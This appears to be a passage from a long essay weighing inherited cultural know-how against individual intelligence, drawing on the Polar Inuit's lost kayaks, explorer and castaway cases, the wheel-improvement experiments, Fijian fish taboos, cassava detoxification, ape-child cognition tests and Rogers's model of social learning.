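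The epidemic struck in the 1820s and apparently killed the people who had the missing knowledge. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so they also lost the tools they could have copied. Two explorers who wintered with them, Elisha Kane in 1853 and Isaac Hayes in 1861, found that their snow houses lacked the usual long entrance tunnels and that they had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters, the three-pronged spears that other Inuit used for fish. Without this equipment, Boyd and colleagues write, they could not hunt caribou and could catch seals for only part of the year. They also had no efficient way to catch the char that filled their streams.

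About 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island migrated to the region and brought the tools with them. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population, which had been falling, began to grow. This makes it hard to argue that they had stopped wanting kayaks or had found something better. Unlike Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek, the Polar Inuit had known what they needed to make, but they still could not make it.

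After 1862, the Polar Inuit at first built the wide, heavy type of kayak that migrants had brought from Baffin Island. Over the next half century, their kayaks came to resemble the slim ones of West Greenland, which Boyd and colleagues think their ancestors had used. People who could not produce a kayak from memory could apparently improve one once they had a working example, although they may also have copied some of the changes from other Greenlanders.

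This case also has weaknesses. Boyd and colleagues infer the cause of the loss from later reports, as they acknowledge. A shortage of wood may also have contributed, since kayak frames and bows require it and northwest Greenland has no forests. The Inuit's rapid adoption of the tools shows that they had enough wood by the 1860s, but they may have had more than before because Kane had abandoned his ship in the region in 1855. The epidemic would also have left fewer people to experiment. This last point is consistent with the view of Boyd and colleagues, who expect small, isolated populations to lose complex skills. They cite Tasmania, where the tool kit became simpler after the island separated from mainland Australia, and Pacific islands whose people apparently lost canoes, pottery, or the bow and arrow.

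The Polar Inuit also did not die out. They had fewer tools than before, but the know-how they still had was enough to live on in one of the coldest inhabited places on Earth. Kane's crew endured 21 months of hunger, scurvy and frostbite severe enough for amputations there before he led them away in open boats, according to Stanford Magazine. The loss of the kayak therefore shows that capable people may be unable to rebuild a complex technique, but not that they will die without it.

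### How the famous cases were chosen

Boyd and colleagues say that the lost explorer experiment has been repeated "many times". They describe one case, Franklin's, and refer the reader elsewhere for Burke and Wills. Henrich adds Strain and a few others. The classroom lesson from OpenEvo uses two stories, about explorers in the Australian outback and about the Polar Inuit. Most of the argument therefore rests on a handful of cases, and the explorers in them are famous because so many of them died.

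Choosing cases because they ended in a certain way is called selection on the outcome, and it hides how often similar cases end differently. Suppose 100 parties run out of supplies in unfamiliar country. Ninety know nothing of local methods, ten know them well, and half the parties in each group die. Know-how made no difference in this example, but 45 of the 50 parties that died lacked it, because most parties did. Someone who studied only those 50 could wrongly conclude that ignorance killed them. To find out whether know-how matters, a researcher has to compare death rates in the two groups, which means counting the parties that survived.

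Two groups from the far south of South America show how much the conclusion depends on which cases are chosen. In 1851 seven British missionaries led by Allen Gardiner starved in Tierra del Fuego while they waited for a supply ship. Near the end they were eating mice, limpets and boiled seaweed. Fuegians had lived on that coast for thousands of years, so the case seems to show that outsiders need local know-how to survive. But a case from 1834 suggests that they can sometimes manage without it. That year HMS *Beagle* picked up five deserters from an American whaler on the coast of southern Chile. They had lived for thirteen months on seal meat, shellfish and wild celery, and the *Beagle*'s captain thought them healthier than any five of his own crew. A sixth man had died in a fall.

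Survivors' stories can also become better known. The *Grafton* story sold well in two languages, and the Department of Conservation says it is thought to have inspired Jules Verne's novel *The Mysterious Island*. Groups of castaways who all died usually left no book, and some may have left no trace. The public also forgets parties that came through without much trouble, such as the six naval expeditions that Park and Stenton compared with Franklin's. The well-known cases are therefore mostly extreme successes or failures, and nobody can correct for this without knowing which cases are missing.

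Choosing cases by their outcome is a serious problem for a general rule that outsiders without local know-how usually die, and for any estimate of how much know-how improves their chances. It does not undermine the more modest claim that intelligence is not sufficient, because one sound case in which capable people failed for lack of know-how is enough to show that, however the case was found.

### What a fair sample would record

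A fair sample would start with every party that had to live off unfamiliar country in a given region and period, whatever happened to it. For each party, researchers would record the number of people and their health, their food and equipment, the season, and how long they were stranded. They would distinguish the skills the party brought from home from those local people taught it, and would record gifts of food separately from teaching. They would count deaths by cause, because deaths from shipwreck or infection are weak evidence about know-how. They would also record how local people fared in the same seasons, since a famine that killed residents too would not be a fair test of newcomers.

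Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, lists 11 known wrecks on the country's subantarctic islands between 1833 and 1908. Nine left castaways and two had no known survivors. The list selects wrecks by location rather than outcome, which avoids much of the bias in studying famous cases, although an unknown number of other ships disappeared in the Southern Ocean with everyone aboard. However, the castaways had no local people to learn from, so the list cannot show what difference such teaching would have made. After the wrecks of the 1860s, the New Zealand government began leaving food and clothing on the islands, so later castaways had an easier time.

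The sociologist Nicholas Christakis collected a wider set of cases for his book *Blueprint* (2019). He looked for shipwrecks between 1500 and 1900 in which at least 19 survivors camped together for two months or more, and found 20. He was studying how the survivors organised themselves, which is also why he compares the *Grafton* and the *Invercauld*. His rule leaves out groups that died or scattered within weeks, the groups most likely to have failed to find food.

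*Public versus Private Initiative in Arctic Exploration*, by the economist Jonathan Karpoff (2001), has the most useful data on expeditions. It covers 35 government and 57 private expeditions between 1818 and 1909. On average, about 9 per cent of the men on a government expedition died, and about 6 per cent of those on a private one. The government expeditions lost an average of 5.9 men each, or a little over 200 in all. Franklin's expedition, the best-known case in the argument, was far from typical, since its 129 dead account for more than half of that total.

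Karpoff's results also give Boyd and colleagues some support. He found that government expeditions were slow to adopt better clothing, diet, shelter and methods of travel, the kinds of know-how Inuit could have taught them. But he blamed the delay on poor leadership and badly designed incentives. Most of these expeditions carried their own food, so the death rates show how dangerous Arctic exploration was rather than what happened to people who had to feed themselves there.

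No source discussed here compares death rates between stranded parties that learned local methods and similar parties that did not, so it is still unknown how often know-how alone determined whether a party survived. The evidence supports only the limited rule that newcomers do badly when they are numerous, weak or short of supplies in a place where food is hard to get without special techniques. Small, healthy groups have lived for months or years without local teachers where the food was easier to catch, or where they already knew how to hunt it.

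## Experiments and field studies on techniques people do not understand

The expeditions and shipwrecks suggest that some know-how is hard to work out in time, but they don't show what makes it hard. Boyd and colleagues answer that people often inherit techniques that nobody fully understands, while writers who stress reasoning expect users to know more about why their methods work. Researchers have tested these views on students in laboratories, bowmakers in Tanzania and mothers in Fiji.

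### The wheel experiment

In 2019 Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi published an experiment in which students in Lille, France, tried to make a wheel roll faster. The wheel had four spokes, each carrying a weight of about 100 grams, and rolled on its axle down a metre of sloping rails. Each weight could sit at any of 12 positions along its spoke, which allows 20,736 arrangements. Each student chose an arrangement on a computer, an experimenter set the weights and released the wheel, and the computer displayed its speed.

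Two properties determine how fast the wheel goes. One is its moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to set spinning and is lowest when all the weights are close to the axle. The other is the position of its centre of mass. A wheel that starts with more of its weight above the axle and on the downhill side gets a better start. But moving a weight outwards to shift the centre of mass also increases the moment of inertia, so the fastest wheels are a compromise between the two.

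The students worked in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, and everyone after the first person in a chain could see the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned money for their own wheels and for the next person's, so they had a reason to leave good arrangements behind. After the five attempts, they took a test of causal understanding. They saw ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there was no difference.

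The wheels improved along the chains. On the last attempt, average speed rose from about 124 metres an hour for the first person to 146 for the fifth. The best possible speed was about 154. Understanding did not improve. The first people in the chains averaged 4.6 out of ten and the fifth 4.5, when random guessing would have averaged 3.3.

In another 14 chains, students also wrote a short theory of what made the wheel fast and passed it on. Their wheels improved at about the same rate, and understanding barely changed, though the last people in these chains did slightly better on the test. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both properties, while 32 received one that covered a single property and 18 received nothing relevant. Students who received a theory about one property mainly tried wheels that fitted it, and then scored better on that half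 of the test and worse on the other.

The students evidently had some good intuitions, however, which helped the wheels improve. Each chain made only 25 attempts, yet many of the wheels had their centre of mass in the useful upper part of the downhill side. The experiment therefore shows that a device can get better while its users' understanding stays the same, but not that people with no understanding could have improved it.

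### Lyon and Gothenburg

In *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, François Osiurak of the University of Lyon points out a possible flaw in the test. One of the three answers, "no difference", was never right. Students who assumed that each answer would be right about equally often might have chosen it a third of the time and lost those marks whatever they understood. Osiurak and his colleagues built their own wheel and wrote two 24-question tests without that option. They also tested a control group who never used the wheel. In their experiment, understanding rose along with speed.

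Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024) report a third version of the wheel experiment, with 90 people in Gothenburg, in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*. They reused the ten pairs of wheels from Lille but removed the "no difference" option. Scores rose only slightly along the chains, so that option probably does not fully explain why the Lille and Lyon results differ. The longer Lyon tests may have been better at detecting small gains.

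The Gothenburg group also graded the theories that participants wrote. The theories improved over the first four people in a chain, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Scores on the test, which asked participants to compare pictures of wheels, were related to neither the quality of their theories nor the speed of their wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the test measured the wrong skill, because participants had practised building wheels.

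This criticism of the Lille result is fair, but the graded theories are also an imperfect measure. Everyone after the first person had read the previous person's theory, so the theories may have improved partly because people copied and edited them. Theories and speeds also both improved along the chains, so they would be correlated even if neither affected the other.

| Version | Measure of understanding | Speed | Understanding |
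|---|---|---|---|
| Lille | Ten pairs of wheels, with "no difference" as an option | Rose | Stayed flat |
| Lyon | Two 24-question tests without that option | Rose | Rose |
| Gothenburg | The Lille pairs without that option, and graded theories | Rose | Scores rose slightly; theories improved more clearly |

In all three versions, people built faster wheels when they started from someone else's. Whether their understanding also improved depends on how the experimenters measured it. The task was quite unlike making a kayak or a parka. Participants spent about half an hour or less choosing positions on a screen, and some in Gothenburg did not notice the real wheel at first. Participants never learned by handling the materials, as people do in most crafts, and all had studied some physics at school.

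### What Hadza bowmakers know

Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood studied the question among the Hadza of Tanzania, foragers who hunt with bows they make themselves. According to ASU News' *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), Harris was interested in the role of causal knowledge in manufacture. The researchers asked skilled bowmakers about the trade-offs in making a bow and compared their answers with the findings of engineers and experimenters. A bow has many more properties to balance than the wheel, and these makers had years of practice.

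The bowmakers understood some but not all of the trade-offs. In GPS Daily's *Tanzanian bow and arrow hunters offer insight on evolution of technology*, Boyd says that complex technologies can evolve "with only partial causal understanding". Harris adds that the makers were more likely to have causal knowledge of some key features than of others. This counts against the ideas that traditional craftsmen merely repeat what they saw their elders do and that they could derive the whole design from principles.

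Researchers who rely on interviews can underestimate what a craftsman knows. Much of a bowmaker's skill may be tacit knowledge, which he cannot fully put into words. He might feel that one limb is too stiff and scrape it down correctly, yet answer wrongly when asked how stiffness affects an arrow's speed.

The interviews also can't show how the bow's design arose. Someone long ago may have reasoned out a feature whose purpose later makers forgot, or makers may have found by accident that it worked and explained it afterwards. The Hadza study is therefore better evidence of what a newcomer could learn from bowmakers now than of how much their ancestors understood. A newcomer who asked for reasons would get some good ones, but not enough to design the bow from scratch.

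### Fish taboos in Fiji

A bow maker can quickly tell whether a bow shoots well, but it is much harder to tell whether a food harms an unborn child. Henrich and Henrich (2010), in *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, studied how women on Yasawa Island in Fiji avoid such food. The danger there is ciguatera, a poisoning caused by toxins from microscopic algae. The toxins build up along the food chain and reach their highest levels in large predatory fish. Poisoning can cause months of pain, diarrhoea and strange sensations, such as cold water feeling hot. Medical research indicates that the toxins can harm a foetus and pass into breast milk.

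Of 60 randomly chosen adults in three villages, 58 per cent remembered at least one poisoning. Everyone normally eats the risky species, and moray eel and turtle are prized. But when Henrich and Henrich interviewed 70 mothers about pregnancy, more than 87 per cent listed each of the five toxic kinds in the survey as forbidden: rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle. Hardly any women avoided staples such as yams and cassava.

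To see whether the taboos worked, the researchers asked 75 women when they had suffered fish poisoning. The women's average rate was 7.0 per cent a year in ordinary adult life, 4.3 per cent during pregnancy and 2.7 per cent while breastfeeding. These differences are statistically clear but rest on few cases. On average, a woman had spent 2.7 years pregnant and 4.7 years breastfeeding, so the rates imply roughly nine poisonings during pregnancy and ten during breastfeeding across the whole group, compared with about 14 and 25 at the ordinary rate. Henrich and Henrich acknowledge that something other than the taboos may have lowered the risk. They also counted poisonings among mothers, not harm to babies, whom the taboos are supposed to protect.

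Few women had worked out the taboos for themselves. *Adaptive Taboos*, the supplement to Henrich and Henrich's paper, reports that 77 per cent said they had learned them from their mothers and 61 per cent from their grandmothers. Only 4 per cent mentioned direct experience, and they had also learned from other people. In one group of villagers, nearly a quarter also named "wise women", older women known for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. This fits Boyd and colleagues' theory that people learn from their families with little effort, then check what they have learned against the most respected members of the community.

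The women agreed that forbidden fish would harm the child but disagreed about what the harm would be. About two-thirds of the mothers could name a case in which breaking a taboo had hurt a baby. Many described the same few incidents, often with different details. A woman who knew only about those incidents would have had no reason to avoid rock cod, shark or red snapper.

The women did have a word for poisonous fish, *ika gaga*, and applied it to most of the dangerous species on the list. Anyone who knows that barracuda can make an adult ill for weeks could reasonably suspect that it is bad for an unborn child. Sharks and turtles are better evidence for Boyd and colleagues' view, because the women avoided them during pregnancy even though they did not class them as poisonous.

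The taboos also included some mistakes. During pregnancy, 37 per cent of the women avoided octopus and 19 per cent avoided freshwater eels, neither of which carries the toxin. Henrich and Henrich suggest that some women extended the ban on moray eels to freshwater eels, which look similar. If so, people do reason about inherited rules, and their reasoning sometimes makes the rules less accurate.

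### Bitter cassava

Cassava processing is the best-known example of a technique whose steps seem pointless to the people who follow them. Cassava feeds hundreds of millions of people, but bitter varieties contain a lot of linamarin, a compound that releases cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava. They scrape and grate the roots, then wash the pulp to separate the fibre, starch and liquid. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the fibre and starch to stand for about two more days before baking them.

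Cooks take this trouble because cassava contains linamarin, which releases cyanide when an enzyme splits it. Linamarin and the enzyme occupy different parts of the plant's cells. Grating breaks the cells and brings the two together, so the cyanide is released while the cook can still get rid of it. Washing removes some of the poison, standing gives the enzyme time to work, and heat drives off much of the remaining cyanide. Boiling whole roots is less effective because the heat destroys the enzyme before it has finished, leaving linamarin in the food.

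A cook who boiled cassava but skipped the grating and waiting would find it hard to discover the danger. Henrich points out that boiling can remove the bitter taste and prevent the vomiting and stomach pain that follow a large dose of cyanide. A family could eat the boiled roots for years and think them safe. Smaller doses do their damage slowly. They can cause goitre where the diet lacks iodine, and they contribute to konzo, a permanent paralysis of the legs that mostly strikes people who eat little protein. The cook would save hours of work and might never connect the later illness with the change. Burke and Wills faced a similar delay with nardoo, but it lasted weeks rather than years.

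Portuguese traders took cassava from South America to Africa without the Amazonian methods of preparing it. Henrich dates this to the early seventeenth century and treats the result as a natural experiment. Some African communities developed or adopted effective methods, but chronic cyanide poisoning was still a serious health problem there centuries later. In his view, generations of intelligent people with every reason to protect their children had not fully solved the problem.

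A critic can object that the African evidence also shows people noticing the danger and reasoning about it. Bitterness is a warning, and a large dose of the poison makes people ill within hours. Farmers in many parts of Africa know that bitter roots are poisonous, and some plant them deliberately because thieves and animals leave them alone. They soak the roots for days, ferment them, or dry and pound them, which can work well. Outbreaks of konzo often come during drought or war, when hungry families shorten the soaking or have little else to eat. These families may know the right method but lack the time, water or food to follow it.

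The objection is strong against any claim that people cannot detect cassava poisoning at all, but weaker against Henrich's point about slow harm. People who learn that a root makes them vomit have a reason to process it until the vomiting stops. They have no similar sign that further processing would prevent paralysis years later.

The philosophical paper *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* accepts that people can pass on cassava processing without knowing the reasons for it, but argues that reasons become important when conditions change and someone has to adapt the technique. Cassava in Africa fits this argument well, because a cook who knows that the poison needs time to escape can judge which shortcuts are dangerous in a drought instead of guessing.

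### The case for technical reasoning

In *The elephant in the room*, Osiurak and Emanuelle Reynaud make the broadest case against the view that people mostly copy. They argue that researchers have concentrated on social skills such as imitation and teaching, and neglected the individual's ability to reason about physical objects, which they call technical reasoning. This ability need not involve words, so a person can have it and still be unable to state a theory. Their evidence includes experiments in which people see only a finished object, without meeting its maker, and still improve on it.

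In *Technical reasoning alone does not take humans this far*, Derex and Boyd reply that they never denied a role for reasoning. They claim that techniques can improve without a matching improvement in understanding. They also doubt that the laboratory results apply to real tools, because experimenters choose objects simple enough to work out in a short session and let people study them undisturbed. Participants have also already learned a great deal from others. A physics student gets more out of a lecture by Einstein than someone who has never studied physics, but mostly because of earlier teaching.

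Derex and Boyd's other argument is that nobody would have the time and energy to reinvent all the equipment a person needs in the Arctic. Even if someone could reinvent the Inuit kayak from driftwood and sealskin, it would be of little use without warm clothes, harpoons and the rest. This argument is more persuasive than saying that nobody could understand a kayak, because it holds even if a clever person could solve each separate problem.

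In *Adaptation without Insight?*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny questions how much of traditional technology people could have built up without understanding it. Detoxified food is a favourable case for Boyd and colleagues because a cook can repeat the same steps every time. Other techniques require more decisions. Pieces of wood vary and animals behave unpredictably, so a bowmaker or hunter who could only repeat fixed steps would often fail. The Hadza bowmakers' partial understanding is roughly what one would expect if Sterelny is right.

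The psychologist Cecilia Heyes criticises both sides. In a 2017 review of Henrich's book, she and Ellen Clarke sympathised with its general view but wanted a more exact account of the mental processes behind cultural learning and of how selection among cultural practices works. In *The cognitive reality of causal understanding*, Heyes adds that Boyd and Henrich's school defines copying by its results, as one person doing something and another then doing the same. This definition leaves open whether the copier understood the action. Two apprentices may make identical bows, one by following each movement and the other by understanding the purpose and working out the rest.

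Heyes also thinks that Osiurak's group has not defined technical reasoning clearly enough. It could be a special way of thinking that evolved along with tools, or ordinary reasoning applied to tools. If it is ordinary reasoning, the experiments show only that people in modern Western societies reason when they handle objects. People elsewhere may rely more on copying. She cites a study in which children in Vanuatu reproduced a sequence of actions, including steps that had no effect, more faithfully than American children.

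This dispute matters less than it might seem for the argument from lost explorers, because a traveller who doesn't understand a technique faces the same difficulty whether its inventors discovered it by accident or understood it fully and never passed on the reasons.

### Asking, watching and taking things apart

A newcomer with willing hosts could learn a lot by asking, if he asked what to do and not only why. The mothers on Yasawa could tell a visitor which fish to avoid. If the visitor asked exactly how eating turtle would harm her baby, she would get conflicting answers and might wrongly conclude that the rule was a superstition. Hadza bowmakers could explain more, but someone who used only the parts of their method they could explain would probably make a worse bow than someone who copied all of it.

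Watching can make up for some missing knowledge. A visitor to a Tukanoan household could see the women grate, wash and bake, and could copy every step without knowing any chemistry. But he might try to improve the process. He might think the two days of standing were only for convenience and skip them when he was hungry. Someone who knows he doesn't understand a technique does better to copy even the steps that look useless, because confidence in his own reasoning can do harm. He also has to be there for the whole process, which for some techniques starts months before anyone uses the product.

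People can learn more about how an object was made by examining it when the object is simple. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, had people make baskets and found that teaching helped but was not essential. They think that someone who found a discarded tool with scraps of food beside it might work out what it was for and how to make another. They consider this increasingly implausible as an object's construction becomes harder to work out from the object itself. A finished bow shows its shape and lashings but not how long the wood dried. A cassava cake shows almost nothing of the days of preparation before baking, and a taboo leaves no object to examine.

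If his hosts had fled, or if he had driven them away, the newcomer would have to experiment. He could improve a bow by trial and error, as the students improved their wheels, because he could compare the result of each attempt with the last. The effects of eating cassava, or of eating fish during pregnancy, may appear long after the meal or take a form that he does not connect with it. The students also started with a wheel that someone had already built and a computer that gave them its speed.

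## Whether more intelligence could have replaced the missing knowledge

A newcomer with no local people to copy has to search for a method himself, and a more intelligent one would presumably search better. The expeditions provide no evidence of how much better a far more intelligent crew would have done, because the argument depends on the explorers having been about as intelligent as the local people.

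Lost explorers and the local people around them were about equally intelligent, but only the local people knew how to live there. We can learn something about the value of local knowledge by comparing the two groups, but not whether greater intelligence would have saved the explorers without it. Some explorers were no doubt cleverer than others, but nobody measured this, and the differences within a ship's crew are small next to the difference between humans and other apes.

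The cases show that people failed to invent what they needed to survive in a new habitat, but not how far short they fell. This limit matters for wider lessons about intelligence, but it does not weaken the case against the cognitive niche hypothesis, which concerns the intelligence that humans actually have.

### Searching for a safe recipe

Suppose a poisonous seed becomes safe only after six steps, such as soaking, grinding and heating, and there are four ways to do each step. That makes 4⁶, or 4,096, possible recipes. If only one works, and a bad one takes 30 days to make anyone ill, a cook who tested one recipe at a time would need about 336 years to try them all, and on average about half that to find the right one.

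Real techniques involve similar numbers of combinations. In *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, Boyd and Richerson list some of the choices in building a kayak: the shape of the frame, whether to add a keel, how to join the parts, which animal's skin to use, whether the animal should be male or female, and when to kill it. Each additional choice multiplies the number of possible boats.

Several things can shorten the search.

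| What changes | Tests | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4,096 | About 336 years |
| Reasoning rules out two of the four options at each step | 64 | About 5 years |
| The cook can judge each step separately | 24 | About 2 years |
| Results show within an hour | 4,096 | About 171 days without a break |
| Reasoning rules out half the options, and results show within an hour | 64 | Under 3 days |

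Reasoning can greatly reduce the number of recipes a cook has to test, because the reductions at each step multiply. She might guess that the poison is inside the seed, so that washing works better after grinding than before. If she can discard half the options at each of six steps, she has 64 recipes to test instead of 4,096. This is the best reason to think that greater intelligence could replace a good deal of inherited know-how. But if she discards the right option at any step, she will test all 64 recipes, find that none of them work, and perhaps conclude that the seed is inedible.

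Judging the steps separately saves even more time if each correct step removes some of the poison and makes the illness milder. But if nobody feels better until all six steps are right, the cook gets no sign that she has five of them right. Boyd and colleagues make a related point that a small random change to an imperfect bow has about an even chance of improving it, whereas a large change helps only if it happens to move the design towards a distant better one. Tinkering therefore works when performance changes gradually with the design.

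The wheel in the Lille experiment had 20,736 possible arrangements, five times as many as the recipe, yet chains of students got most of the way to the best speed in 25 attempts. The number of combinations alone is therefore a poor guide to how hard a technique is to discover. The argument from lost explorers needs more than the number of choices in a kayak to show that a clever person couldn't make a decent one.

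Fast feedback helps even a cook who does not reason at all. An intelligent cook can sometimes get faster feedback, for instance by feeding the seed to an animal that falls ill sooner. But thinking harder does not make a slow disease appear faster, so unless she finds an earlier sign of harm, each test still takes 30 days.

A modern chemist could find such a sign. She could identify the poison, work out from its properties which steps would remove it, and measure what was left in a sample without feeding it to anyone. She might have a safe recipe within days, in a place she had never visited, without asking anyone who lived there. But she would be relying on chemistry and instruments that other people had developed elsewhere. Her success would count against the view that newcomers need local know-how, though it wouldn't show that intelligence is enough without knowledge inherited from others.

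At Cooper Creek, Wills had about six weeks on nardoo, enough time for one 30-day test. With three men, he could have run three tests at once, each man eating nardoo prepared in a different way. But the men were already weak when they began, so if one declined faster than the others, Wills would have struggled to tell whether the recipe was the cause. More intelligence would have been more useful for the party's other problems. Without a long series of trials, they could have thought of leaving a fresh mark on a tree, keeping some fish-hooks, or making peace with neighbours who brought cooked fish.

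### Comparing children with apes

Comparing species is the obvious way to study what a difference in intelligence does. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who had been talking for about a year but were still years away from school. Human brains are about three times the size of those of other great apes. The children should have done better on every kind of task if a larger brain simply improves all abilities, but mainly on social tasks if humans are specialised for learning from one another.

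The physical tasks involved space, quantities and causes, such as keeping track of a hidden reward or choosing a suitable tool. Children and chimpanzees both got 68 per cent right, and orangutans 59 per cent. On the social tasks, which involved communicating, learning by observation and reading others' intentions, children scored 74 per cent, chimpanzees 36 and orangutans 33. The gap was widest when subjects watched someone solve a simple but not obvious problem and then had to solve it themselves. Children succeeded 86 per cent of the time, chimpanzees 10 per cent and orangutans 7 per cent. Each subject had only three trials at this, but with more than a hundred children and a hundred chimpanzees the difference is too large to be chance.

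Children and chimpanzees tied overall on the physical tasks but differed on individual ones. Children scored 85 per cent at working out where a reward was from the noise it made, and chimpanzees scored 61. But 74 per cent of the chimpanzees managed to pull in a reward with a stick, compared with only 23 per cent of the children. Herrmann and colleagues admit that the children's lead on the first kind of task leaves open another explanation, that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions. That explanation would fit Pinker's theory, which centres on cause-and-effect reasoning.

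The comparison is also complicated by age, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and well into their development, while the children were near the beginning of theirs. Human adults are far better than chimpanzees at physical problems. Herrmann and colleagues attribute this largely to what children absorb from their culture, and think that a child raised outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. A defender of individual intelligence could answer that the brain also matures after the age of two and a half. Researchers can't ethically raise children without culture to settle the matter.

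Other researchers have since given all or part of the battery to ten more primate species and four parrot species, according to *Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals*. Some of the results make the original study harder to interpret. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, tested 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised that they did about as well as the apes. The title of another study, *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, reports a similar match for a bird. The same paper mentions that bonobos performed much like the chimpanzees.

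If apes, monkeys and ravens all get similar scores, they may be more alike than people supposed, or the tasks may be too coarse to measure their differences. If the tasks are too coarse, a tie between toddlers and chimpanzees on physical tasks is weak evidence that they reason equally well. The children's lead in social learning is more secure, because the tasks were evidently good enough to detect it. The study therefore gives good evidence that humans learn unusually well from others from an early age, but much weaker evidence that they have no other advantage.

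The evidence cannot completely separate social learning from reasoning, because no known species has one at a human level and the other at a chimpanzee's level.

### What copying adds to a population

*Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers 1988) opened this debate by showing that copying need not make a population better off. Its mathematical model describes an imaginary species, the snerdwump, whose environment can be in one of two states, each with one right behaviour. A snerdwump that gets it right has a fitness (expected reproductive success) of *w* + *b*, and one that gets it wrong has *w* − *b*, so random guessing averages *w*.

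Individual learners always find the right behaviour, but the effort costs them a share *c* of the benefit. Their fitness is *w* + *b*(1 − *c*), whatever the others do. Social learners copy a randomly chosen member of the previous generation at no cost. That individual may have been a copier too, so the information can be many generations old. In each generation there is a probability *u* that the environment is reshuffled into one state or the other at random, after which old information is no better than a guess. If a proportion *p* of the population copies, a copier's average fitness is

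*w* + *b*(1 − *p*)(1 − *u*) / (1 − *p*(1 − *u*)).

Rogers illustrates this with *w* = 1, *b* = 1, *c* = 0.9 and *u* = 0.8, which means that learning on one's own takes a lot of effort and the world changes often. Those values give the following results.

| Share who copy | Fitness of an individual learner | Fitness of a copier | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
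| 25% | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| 56% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1.10 | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| Everyone | – | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A few copiers raise average fitness slightly, because they avoid the effort of learning. But copying spreads until it no longer has an advantage, which happens with these values when about 56 per cent of the population are copiers. Copiers and learners then both have a fitness of 1.10, the same as in a population without copiers.

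In this model, the final level of fitness depends entirely on how efficiently individuals learn for themselves. If snerdwumps became a little cleverer and *c* fell from 0.90 to 0.85, everyone's fitness would settle at 1.15, including that of pure copiers, who therefore depend on the intelligence of others.

Rogers thought that human culture must help people through some feature his model leaves out. His candidates include the ones Boyd and colleagues describe, such as people improving on what they copy.

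Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007), in *Critical Social Learning*, offered one solution, the critical social learner, who copies first and works the problem out alone only if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory. Suppose, using Rogers's numbers, that everyone learns this way and can tell immediately, without losing fitness, whether a behaviour works. The whole previous generation then ended up with the right behaviour for its time, and that behaviour is still right 60 per cent of the time, because half of the reshuffles leave the environment in the same state. In those cases the learner gets the full benefit and has a fitness of 2. In the other 40 per cent it has to learn alone, and its fitness after the effort of learning is 1.10. The average is 1.64, compared with the 1.10 that either pure type can sustain.

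*When does selection favor learning from the old?* reports that theorists have shown that culture raises a population's fitness only if it makes individual learning more accurate or less burdensome. The critical learner meets that condition because it learns individually only when it needs to. But the figure of 1.64 assumes that the learner can quickly and reliably check what it copied. People who eat half-processed cassava can feel satisfied for years, so they would keep the bad recipe. Others might abandon a good recipe after an unrelated illness.

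*Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning* reports more recent simulations that vary the learners' mental capacity directly. Each simulation began with 200 agents that could not learn socially and let the ability arise by mutation over 10,000 trials. Selection favoured social learning most at intermediate levels of capacity. A natural interpretation is that very limited agents cannot use what others know, while very capable ones need it less. The advantage was also greater in more complex environments, so an agent that can manage alone in a simple environment may still benefit from others in a complex one. However, these were abstract agents in an artificial task, and the simulations measured how strongly selection favoured social learning, not whether a capable agent without it could live somewhere like King William Island.

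### Who supplied the know-how

People who agree with Pinker can accept that we inherit most of what we know and still ask how anyone first learned it. Boyd and Richerson quote his claim, in a 1997 book, that models of cultural transmission "explain how ideas become popular, but not where ideas come from". They compare his view of culture to a library, where librarians decide which books to keep, but someone who wants to understand a novel's plot has to study its author.

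The first people on the Arctic coast had to work out for themselves how to hunt seals through the ice. Somebody had to notice the breathing holes, guess that a seal would return to one, and try to strike it there. Others had to recognise that the method was worth copying, and each hunter since then has had to apply it to a particular hole in particular snow. A population that copied perfectly and never reasoned would keep the same tools for ever, even after the animals they were made for had gone. On this view, Franklin's men had only their own intelligence to rely on, while the Netsilik also had the results of a thousand years of other people's reasoning. Pinker (2013), in *Language as an Adaptation to the Cognitive Niche*, treats language as a means of sharing what people have worked out about causes and effects, which means that much of what passes between generations is itself the product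 of reasoning.

Boyd and colleagues reply with cases in which nobody worked out very much. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters could not fire them from a kayak, because the boat swung off course while they picked up the gun and took aim. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer began looking for a way to steady it. He tried trailing a line behind the boat, which did not work. Then he fixed a wooden plate to the stern, half under water, imitating the rudders on European ships. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters made bad copies and hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The plates turned out to work there, and over the next fifty years other hunters improved them into the modern kayak keel.

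This story supports both sides. Reimer understood the problem and borrowed an idea from a different kind of boat, and the younger men noticed when their kayaks stopped swinging. But Reimer needed an existing rudder to imitate, the most important change came from embarrassment, and it took two generations to complete the work.

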